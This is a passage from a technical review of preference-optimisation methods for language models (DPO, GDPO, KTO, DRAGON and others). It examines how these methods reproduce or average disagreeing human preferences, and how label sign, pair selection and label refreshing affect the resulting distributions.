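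$$\mathrm{NBC}(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[P(y\succ y')\right]$$

This is the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers $y$ to an alternative drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, the distribution of answers in the dataset. The name comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for each rival that a voter ranks below it. $\mathcal{D}$ can affect the ranking when people disagree, but not when everyone has the same rewards.

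In one of the paper's examples, there are two equally common types of people and three answers. The first type's rewards for the answers are 6, 1 and 4, and the second type's are 3, 9 and 4. The dataset contains the first two answers equally often. DPO ranks the second answer highest if the third makes up 2% of the dataset, but ranks the first highest if the third makes up 4%, even though people's opinions are the same in both cases. More data of the same kind would not fix this. The two types almost cancel out when people compare the first two answers, so comparisons with the third can decide which of them ranks higher. The first answer beats the third 57% of the time, while the second beats it only 52% of the time.

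Shirali and colleagues also estimated how often this could happen with real opinions. They took 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys and estimated rewards for groups of people with different political leanings. For 306 of the questions, changing which options people compare could change the Borda ranking, and for 136 it could change the top option. Half of the affected questions needed a shift of less than 0.23 in total variation from an even mix of options.

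### Inferring the shares from pooled comparisons

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, try to recover the shares without knowing who made which choice. They assume that every person has a strict ranking of the answers and chooses accordingly. Let $w_i$ be the share of people whose first choice is answer $i$. All of them prefer $i$ to every rival, so

$$w_i\le u_i=\min_{j\neq i}P(i\succ j).$$

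For example, if only 30% of people prefer answer $i$ to some other answer, at most 30% can have $i$ as their first choice. The method sets each answer's probability in proportion to this upper bound, $\pi(i)=u_i/\sum_j u_j$. If 70 people prefer A and 30 prefer B, the bounds are 0.7 and 0.3, and the model reproduces the split exactly.

Exact recovery can be impossible even with only three answers. In the paper's example, one population is split equally among the rankings ABC, BAC and CAB. In another, two thirds of people rank the answers ABC and one third rank them CBA. Both populations prefer A to B, A to C and B to C by two to one, so their pooled comparisons are identical. But first choices split evenly in the first population, while in the second they are 67% for A, none for B and 33% for C. The method gives A 50%, B 25% and C 25% in both cases.

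The shares are certain when the upper bounds add up to 1, because the true shares also add up to 1 and none can exceed its bound. This happens when at most two answers remain after the trainer removes every answer that everybody ranks below some other answer. A larger sum measures how wrong the result could be. In the three-answer example it is 4/3, so every answer gets at least three quarters of its proper share. In the worst case, no method that uses only pooled comparisons of $M$ answers can guarantee every answer more than $2/M$ of its proper share, or 20% with ten answers.

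Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. On average, the film that fell furthest short of its proper share of the probability got 49% of that share, whereas RLHF gave some films no probability. The tradeoff was that people preferred the method's choice to a random film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF's choice.

The language-model results are weaker. When Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned the favourite colours of 1,000 simulated people, the worst-served colour got 8.8% of its share, compared with almost nothing under DPO. In two tests with an 80/20 population, the worst-served side got 14% and 50% of its share, compared with 13% and 38% under DPO. GPT-4.1 had to sort the outputs of those two tests by viewpoint, which added noise.

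*MixDPO* (2026) also works without labels for groups of people. It replaces DPO's single preference strength with a learned distribution of strengths, which stays wider on datasets with conflicting judgements. A wide distribution is a sign of conflict, but it doesn't show what share of people is on each side.

### Stating a belief first

Recovering the shares is unnecessary if the data already contains them. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) points out that few papers train a model's outputs to match a distribution of human values. *No Preference Left Behind* (Yao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) does, and it introduces Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), where "group" means a group of people.

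GDPO makes the model state a belief before it writes its answer. For a question about climate policy, the belief might be "somewhat good job", followed by a response that argues for that view. If $b$ is the belief and $y$ the response, then

$$p_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_b p_\theta(b\mid x)\,p_\theta(y\mid b,x).$$

Training adds together a loss for each factor. The first is a calibration loss:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{cal}}=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(b_0\mid x)\,\|\,p^*(b\mid x)\big)-\log p_\theta(b\mid x)$$

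Here $p^*$ is the share of people who hold each belief, which the trainer can count in the data, and $b_0$ is a short code at the start of the stated belief. The KL term matches the frequencies of the codes to the population, and the second term teaches the model to write out the belief. The other loss is DPO's, with the belief added to the prompt:

$$\ell_{\mathrm{pref}}=-\log\sigma\big(\hat r(y_c)-\hat r(y_r)\big),\qquad \hat r(y)=\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid b_c,x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid b_c,x)}$$

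Here $\hat r$ is the implicit reward given the stated belief. The chosen response $y_c$ expresses the belief $b_c$, and the rejected response $y_r$ expresses a different one.

This is a compromise between fitting the target directly and using labels. The calibration loss sets the proportions, which requires a known target and a short list of beliefs. The pairwise loss only trains the model to write responses that match the belief it has stated. If the model has stated that the policy is bad, a response that argues against the policy is better than one that praises it, however often the model states each belief, so the label can stay fixed throughout training. In the 70/30 example, the model would state belief A 70% of the time, and the labels of A's and B's supporters would no longer conflict because they apply to different prompts.

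Yao and colleagues tested GDPO on questions from GlobalOpinionQA, with separate models for the United States, Pakistan and South Africa. GPT-3.5 rephrased the questions and wrote a response for each possible opinion. In the training pairs, the chosen opinions followed the country's survey results and the rejected ones were random. The table shows the average Jensen-Shannon distance between the model's stated beliefs and the survey results. A distance of zero means a perfect match. Both DPO and GDPO started from the supervised model.

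| | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States, Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan, GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan, Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa, GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa, Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO moved every model further from the survey than before. When the researchers trained with each half of GDPO alone, the calibration loss greatly reduced the distance and the preference loss did not. The improvement in proportions therefore comes from the calibration loss, which isn't pairwise.

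Yao and colleagues also measured DPO's margins, the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. During training, the margins rose for majority opinions but stayed negative and kept falling for minority opinions. GDPO raised both. They take this as evidence that conflicting labels impair DPO, but a negative margin is weaker evidence than the distances in the table, because even the best fit can have one. In the 70/30 example, the best fit has a margin of $+0.85$ for people who chose A and $-0.85$ for people who chose B. These margins are the same at every $\beta$, even in the one case where the trained model reproduces the split exactly.

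The distances measure only stated beliefs, and the responses that follow may favour those beliefs in different proportions. For the United States, GPT-4o judged that the response contained the stated belief in 63% of cases for GPT-2 Large with GDPO and 58% for Pythia with GDPO, compared with 44% and 47% with DPO. If a model stated beliefs A and B in a 70/30 ratio but argued for the one it hadn't stated 40% of the time, only 54% of its responses would favour A.

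A second experiment used Amazon reviews of 692 films. The model first gave a rating from 1 to 5 and then wrote a review to match. Each training pair contrasted a real review with one that gave the same film a different rating. The smaller model was trained on 13,825 pairs and the larger on 73,804. GDPO again matched the distribution of ratings better than DPO and supervised fine-tuning, and its reviews agreed with their ratings more often. This case is easy because reviewers state their belief as a number. For data without explicit beliefs, Yao and colleagues suggest inferring them with software that detects a text's stance.

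### Reflecting people and serving them

Matching the population may not be the right goal. Suppose each of the 100 people is satisfied only with the answer they prefer. A model that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. A model that gives A 70% of the time and B otherwise satisfies $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$ on average. The second model matches the population's split but satisfies fewer people, so DPO's strong tendency to favor the majority answer can be an advantage for an assistant.

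Some methods average people's judgements on purpose. *Aligning Crowd Feedback via Distributional Preference Reward Modelling* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains a reward model to predict what share of people would put a response in each of six categories, from helpful and harmless to unhelpful and harmful. It then converts the shares to an average score, with 1 for the best category and $-3$ for the worst. A response's score doesn't depend on the model's other outputs, so ordinary reinforcement learning can use it.

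Shirali and colleagues also argue for averaging people's rewards. Choices between answers determine each person's rewards only up to a constant, and they prove that a weighted average is essentially the only way to combine the rewards so that these constants don't affect the ranking. DPO doesn't reliably maximise this average either. In their example about summaries, one type of person strongly prefers long ones (a reward of 4, with 1 for medium and 0 for short), a second strongly prefers short ones by the same amounts, and a third slightly prefers medium ones (1, with 0 for the others). The types are equally common, so a model that wrote summaries in proportion to first choices would write each length a third of the time. With $\beta=0.1$ and a reference model that writes each length equally often, the model that best balances average reward against the KL penalty would write medium summaries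 less than 2% of the time, while DPO would write them 36% of the time. The DPO figure is close to a third only because medium summaries happen to win their comparisons narrowly.

No method can learn the average from anonymous labels, even with unlimited data. It becomes possible if every type of person labels every pair. Let $\Delta_u$ be the reward that type $u$ assigns to answer $a$ minus the reward it assigns to $b$. Under the Bradley-Terry model,

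$$\frac{P(\text{all types choose }a)}{P(\text{all types choose }b)}=\prod_u\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)}=\exp\Big(\sum_u\Delta_u\Big).$$

Unanimous choices therefore follow a Bradley-Terry model based on the sum of the rewards, which is the average times the number of types. A DPO loss that uses only unanimous pairs and multiplies the difference in implicit rewards by the number of types is consistent, meaning that it converges to the right model.

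But it wastes data. If ten types of people were each equally likely to choose either output in a pair, all ten would agree only once in 512 attempts on average. Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is unavoidable with more than three types, because any consistent loss that works directly on the model's probabilities must ignore every pair on which people disagree.

In their test with Llama-3-8B and three simulated annotator types, the consistent loss ranked answers in the same order as the average reward 71.7% of the time, compared with 67.4% for DPO. The comparison doesn't show the effect of discarding data, because the researchers redrew the simulated choices for each pair until all three types agreed. A less wasteful method is to train a separate reward model for each type, average their scores, relabel the data and then run DPO. However, this method no longer trains the model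 directly on the annotators' choices, and it requires knowing each annotator's type.

If the system can tell who is asking, it can give each person the answer they prefer instead of a compromise, which would satisfy everyone in the 70/30 example. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, learn different distributions of answers for overlapping groups of people. They tested this on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. For each group, they divided the satisfaction from the best single mix of coffees by the satisfaction their method achieved, so lower is better. For the worst-served group, the ratio averaged 1.08. A method that learned one mix for the whole population scored 1.28, worse than serving the four coffees equally often (1.12).

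A model that simulates a survey has to reproduce disagreement that a good assistant might resolve or work around. Shirali and colleagues warn against using a model trained on average reward to represent a population's preferences, even when averaging was the right way to train it.

If a model is meant to reflect people, its trainer also has to define precisely which people. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of one group and 20% of the other choose A. A model that swaps the two percentages still matches the overall 50/50 split, with a total variation distance of zero, but its distance from each group is 0.6. Because a score for the whole population doesn't reveal this error, the trainer has to score each group separately, which leaves fewer respondents for estimating each target.

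## Where the positions part: sign or size, fixed or refreshed labels

Labels and numerical credits can come from the same set score. A label records only whether an output's probability should rise or fall, while a credit also records the size of the error. The choice between them depends on whether that size matters, whether outputs labelled bad are useful in training, how the trainer chooses which outputs to compare, and how quickly the labels go out of date.

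### Direction without size

*Sample What You Say* tests a version of its method in which each output receives only the sign of its witness advantage:

$$A_i=\mathrm{sign}\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

An output gets $+1$ if its outcome is rarer in the rest of the group than in the target, and $-1$ if it is more common. This amounts to labelling each output desirable or undesirable, with new labels for every group. In the group of nine heads and one tail, with a target of 70% heads, each head gets $-1$ and the tail gets $+1$. The full witness advantage gave them $-0.38$ and $+0.60$.

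The full credit follows the slope of the squared distance to the target, while its sign alone follows the slope of total variation. Total variation sums absolute differences, and the slope of an absolute value is $+1$ or $-1$ whatever the size of the difference. Both distances are zero only at the target, so dropping the size doesn't by itself change where training should end.

Sampling noise also restores some of the lost information about size. For the coin with groups of 64, the average credit for a head is about $-0.93$ when the model produces 80% heads, $-0.58$ at 75% and close to zero at 70%. Near the target, some groups have too many heads and others too few, so the balance between $+1$ and $-1$ reflects how far off the model is. DPO recovers sizes from repeated comparisons in the same way.

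This stops working for rare outcomes. Suppose an outcome should appear 0.1% of the time. Among the other 63 outputs in the group, no appearances is too few and one appearance, or 1.6%, is already too many. The sign therefore depends only on whether the outcome appeared at all, and the average credit for producing it is

$$2\big(1-\pi_\theta(x)\big)^{63}-1.$$

This formula doesn't include the target probability. A model that produces the outcome at its target rate of 0.1% still gets an average credit of $+0.88$ for it, and the credit reaches zero only at about 1.1%, eleven times the target. The credit would reach zero at the same rate if the target were 0.2% or 0.01%. GRPO's subtraction of the group mean changes that rate but doesn't distinguish between outcomes with different targets.

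The full witness advantage avoids the problem because the sizes of its errors let them cancel. When the model produces the outcome 0.1% of the time, the credit is $+0.002$ in about 94% of cases and roughly $-0.03$ or lower in the rest, which averages to zero.

The experiments match this analysis. The hard targets are Zipf distributions, which have a few common outcomes and a long tail of rare ones. On those targets, median total variation (TV) ended at 0.60 when training used only the sign of the credit and 0.10 when it used the full credit. On the other training targets, the figures were 0.151 and 0.132. The next table gives the median excess TV for each family.

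| | Untrained | Sign only | Full witness advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased coin | 0.361 | 0.021 | 0.034 |
| Geometric | 0.372 | 0.028 | 0.050 |
| Poisson | 0.691 | 0.263 | 0.421 |
| Binomial | 0.516 | 0.255 | 0.176 |
| Zipf | 0.563 | 0.523 | 0.024 |

Using only the sign of the credit worked better than using the full credit on three of the five families, possibly because the full credit shrinks as the model approaches the target, which slows progress, and both runs had only 600 steps. For a survey with a handful of common answers, the sign seems to be enough if the trainer recomputes it for every group.

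DRAGON's greedy swaps would make the opposite mistake with rare outcomes. If the target is 0.1% and each set holds 40 outputs, a set without the outcome is closer to the target than a set with one example. Every useful swap would therefore move the rare outcome into the negative set, and training would drive its probability towards zero. The same happens for any target below 1.25%, though larger sets lower this threshold, just as larger groups help the sign-only credit.

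For ordinary rewards, there is some evidence that using the size of reward differences helps. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (Nath, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports higher average rewards than DPO for models trained both to match the differences between a separate reward model's scores and to learn from preference labels. It also reports that the two responses had equal scores in about 17% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, so a label for such a pair records a difference absent from the scores. However, the method also drops the reference model, so the improvement may not come from using the sizes.

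A comparison of greedy labels and numerical credit is still missing. It should use the same set score, starting model and number of generated outputs for both, and include a third run that keeps only the sign of the credit. If that run did as well as the full credit and the greedy labels did worse, the problem would be how the greedy method sorts outputs, not the loss of the credit's size. The score would need to cover some rare categories, because the methods should differ most there.

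### Whether bottom labels help

DPO, KTO and NPO all use bottom labels, which mark outputs as worse or unwanted. An experiment by Li and colleagues raises the question of whether such labels help. When they trained their image model on all the images scored by subset replacement, optimisation was difficult, so they kept only the top 25%. They also tried keeping both the top and bottom 25%. Training on the top 25% alone worked best, and keeping low-scoring images slowed training.

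This is weak evidence against bottom labels. Shared scores don't explain why the bottom of the ranking should be less useful than the top. Fifty images shared each score, so a low-scoring subset probably contained many good images, but a high-scoring subset contained poor ones too. A better explanation may be that lowering an image's probability doesn't determine which other images become more likely. Gradient ascent has the same weakness, which can ruin a model. The test also used a policy gradient, so it doesn't show what DPO or KTO would do with the same images. Their losses push less on an output once its probability falls far enough below its starting value.

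Bottom labels can in principle be useful with set scores. Suppose the coin lands heads 90% of the time and the model produces many batches of ten tosses. The quarter of the batches closest to the 70% target averages about 77% heads, and the worst quarter is all heads. Making the best quarter more likely or the worst quarter less likely moves the model towards the target. Training on the best quarter alone would also stop at the target, because at 70% heads the best quarter averages 70% too.

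Separating the value of bottom labels from the effect of shared scores would require giving each image its own leave-one-out credit. Researchers could then train on the top quarter of images, the bottom quarter, or half of each quarter, keeping the number of images and the overall update size the same in every run. The bottom-only run would be the most informative about NPO, which would have to improve a set score without any examples of what to produce more often.

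### Which outputs get compared

A set score can divide outputs into a positive and a negative set, but DPO also requires choosing which outputs to pair, and that choice can completely change the result. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, the positive set has seven heads and three tails, and the negative set has nine heads and one tail. The next table shows the result DPO with $\beta=1$ would reach if trained to its optimum on many copies of these sets.

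| How the trainer pairs the two sets | Pairs favouring tails | Pairs favouring heads | Trained model's share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative tail with a positive head | 3 | 1 | 57% |
| At random | 2.7 on average | 0.7 on average | 51% |
| Negative tail with a positive tail | 2 | 0 | 0% |

The score, the outputs and their labels are the same in all three rows. Tails wins two more pairs than it loses in each row, but DPO's optimum depends on the ratio of wins to losses. KTO scores each output separately, so the pairing would make no difference to its labels or loss.

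Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) prove in *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* that a scoring rule affects DPO only through the pairs it produces. They tested how much this matters with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that designed simplified engines. A good design had to be feasible and have the right mass, and a critic scored every design on both. They tried several rules for combining the scores and ranking the designs, four of which appear in the table below, and built 4,000 training pairs from each ranking. The starting model, the critic, the pool of designs and the training recipe were the same for every rule.

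| Ranking rule | Pairs shared with the gate | Designs meeting both requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility score as a gate | 100% | 31.1% |
| Feasibility score plus mass score | 9.9% | 13.4% |
| 0.005 × feasibility score plus mass score | 21.0% | 25.8% |
| 0.1 × feasibility score plus mass score | 15.0% | 31.2% |

The same critic can lead to models whose success rates differ by more than a factor of two, although this isn't strictly a test of one score because the rules weigh the two scores differently. Of the weights tried, 0.005 was the best for picking a single winner from a set of designs, but its pairs trained a worse model than the gate's pairs did. A pair also contains a loser, and under the 0.005 rule winners and losers differed a lot in mass but little in feasibility.

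The last row of the table supports the opposite view, because two sets of pairs with little overlap produced equally good models. It is also hard to predict which pairs will work. The researchers registered a criterion for choosing the weight and tested it on another task with three model families, but it did not match the gate in any of them.

The number of times each pair appears matters too. Gopalan and colleagues show that DPO chooses, from the implicit rewards $r$ that the model can represent, the ones that minimise

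$$\sum_{a,a'}n_{a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{a,a'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{a,a'}\big),$$

where $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of comparisons between $a$ and $a'$, $p^*$ is the true probability of preferring $a$, and $p^{\,r}$ is the probability implied by $r$. If the model can match every true preference, the whole sum is zero and the counts don't affect the answer. If it can't, the counts determine which errors DPO accepts.

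In their three-response example, with rewards of 2, 3 and 1, DPO makes the best response the most likely when every pair is compared equally often. It starts to make the second-best response more likely than the best once the second-best and worst responses are compared about 3.65 times as often as each of the other pairs.

A more favourable case is one in which the model can represent the right answer, and pair selection only affects how many labels it needs to find it. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, assume this and prove that with $n$ labels, DPO's shortfall on the usual reward-minus-KL objective is at most

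$$\frac{C}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(I\,\Sigma_D^{\dagger}\big),\qquad \Sigma_D=\mathbb{E}_{e\sim D}\big[g(e)\,g(e)^\top\big].$$

Here $D$ is the rule for drawing pairs, and $g(e)$ measures how each parameter affects the difference in implicit reward within pair $e$. The matrix $\Sigma_D$ measures how much information the chosen pairs give about each direction in which the model could change, and $I$ measures how much a change in each direction affects the model's outputs. The dagger marks a generalised inverse, so the bound is large if the pairs give little information about a direction that strongly affects the outputs. A lower bound of the same form shows that no other method of learning from those pairs can do better by more than a constant factor.

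In simulations, Han and colleagues found that drawing pairs in proportion to the reference model's probabilities worked poorly and barely improved with more labels, while their selection rule did much better. In experiments with language models, the rule also beat arbitrary selection, including in a test that trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on half of a pool of 160,800 human comparisons. All these experiments used ordinary preferences and chose the pairs before collecting any labels.

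Training can sometimes skip most pairs without harming the results. Laboratory measurements give each protein a number, so 474 measured variants yield more than 112,000 possible pairs. *g-DPO* (Ferragu, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) grouped proteins with mutations in similar places and compared only proteins in the same group. Across three protein tasks, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of ordinary DPO, including in laboratory tests on two of the proteins. Training converged 1.7 to 5.4 times faster, but performance fell when the groups became too narrow.

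Much of this redundancy arises because every protein has a fixed score. If A scores higher than B and B higher than C, comparing A with C adds no information about their order. Labels built from scores for whole sets of outputs don't have to form such an order. In the coin example, heads can be preferred in one pair and rejected in the next. The protein result is therefore a poor guide to how many of DRAGON's pairs a trainer could drop.

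A simple check would be to save the positive and negative sets from one run and train DPO on several pairings of the same outputs. KTO on the unpaired sets could serve as a control. If the DPO models differed much in their set scores on fresh outputs, researchers comparing DPO with other methods would have to report how they formed the pairs.

### Fresh outputs and fresh labels

On-policy training trains the model on new outputs with new labels. With an ordinary reward, only the outputs can become outdated, but with a distributional reward, the labels can too. Gopalan and colleagues cite earlier work arguing that DPO can fail when its data cover the possible outputs too poorly, which is a reason to collect new outputs.

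Comparisons of offline and on-policy training that use ordinary rewards therefore can't show how often to refresh distributional labels. Lanchantin and colleagues' comparison involved diversity, but their task set no target frequency, so it couldn't show whether a model had overshot. Li and colleagues used a distributional reward but didn't compare their refreshed image pool with a fixed one.

Labels go out of date faster the further the model moves between refreshes, but near the target, stale labels do less harm if they include sizes. Suppose the coin is at 71% heads, the target is 70%, and direction-only labels lower the log-odds of heads by 0.05 per step. If the trainer refreshes the labels after every step, the model stays within about one percentage point of the target. If the trainer waits ten steps, the model falls to 60%. A numerical credit that lowers the log-odds by 0.05 per step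 at 80% heads would lower them by only 0.005 per step at 71%, so ten steps without a refresh would take the model almost exactly to 70%.

Fresh outputs also have a drawback, since a model can't get a label for something it no longer produces. If the coin has drifted to 99.9% heads, two batches of 40 tosses contain a tail only 7.7% of the time. Otherwise, greedy swapping has nothing to swap. DRAGON draws about a tenth of its clips from the reference model to protect quality, and doing the same would help here. With eight of the 80 tosses from the original 90% coin, at least one tail appears 60% of the time. This adds a small bias, because the sets no longer describe the current model exactly. If the labels balance when the mixed tosses are 70% heads, the model itself is at about 68%.

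Cieślak and Łubiński found a similar problem when they retrained verifiers, which are models that check outputs. The verifiers judged whether programs for processing heart recordings would stay within time and memory limits. The retraining data were correctly labelled outputs from improved models, which seldom broke those limits. In one of four settings, the chance that the verifier ranked an acceptable program above an unacceptable one fell from 100% to 76.5%. In the other three it stayed above 99%. Adding an equal number of outputs from the original model kept it at 100% in all four. This result is for verifiers, not generators, but it shows that correct, up-to-date labels can be insufficient when the fresh outputs omit the cases that matter.

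An experiment on survey answers could separate the effect of refreshing outputs from the effect of refreshing labels. One run would keep both fixed, and another would refresh both. A third would keep the old outputs but relabel them using the current model's answer frequencies, and a fourth would generate new outputs but label them using the frequencies from the start of training. The third run matters most for DPO and KTO. If its model matched the survey's proportions, offline datasets could remain useful for distributional rewards, provided that the trainer kept measuring the model's answer frequencies and updating the labels.
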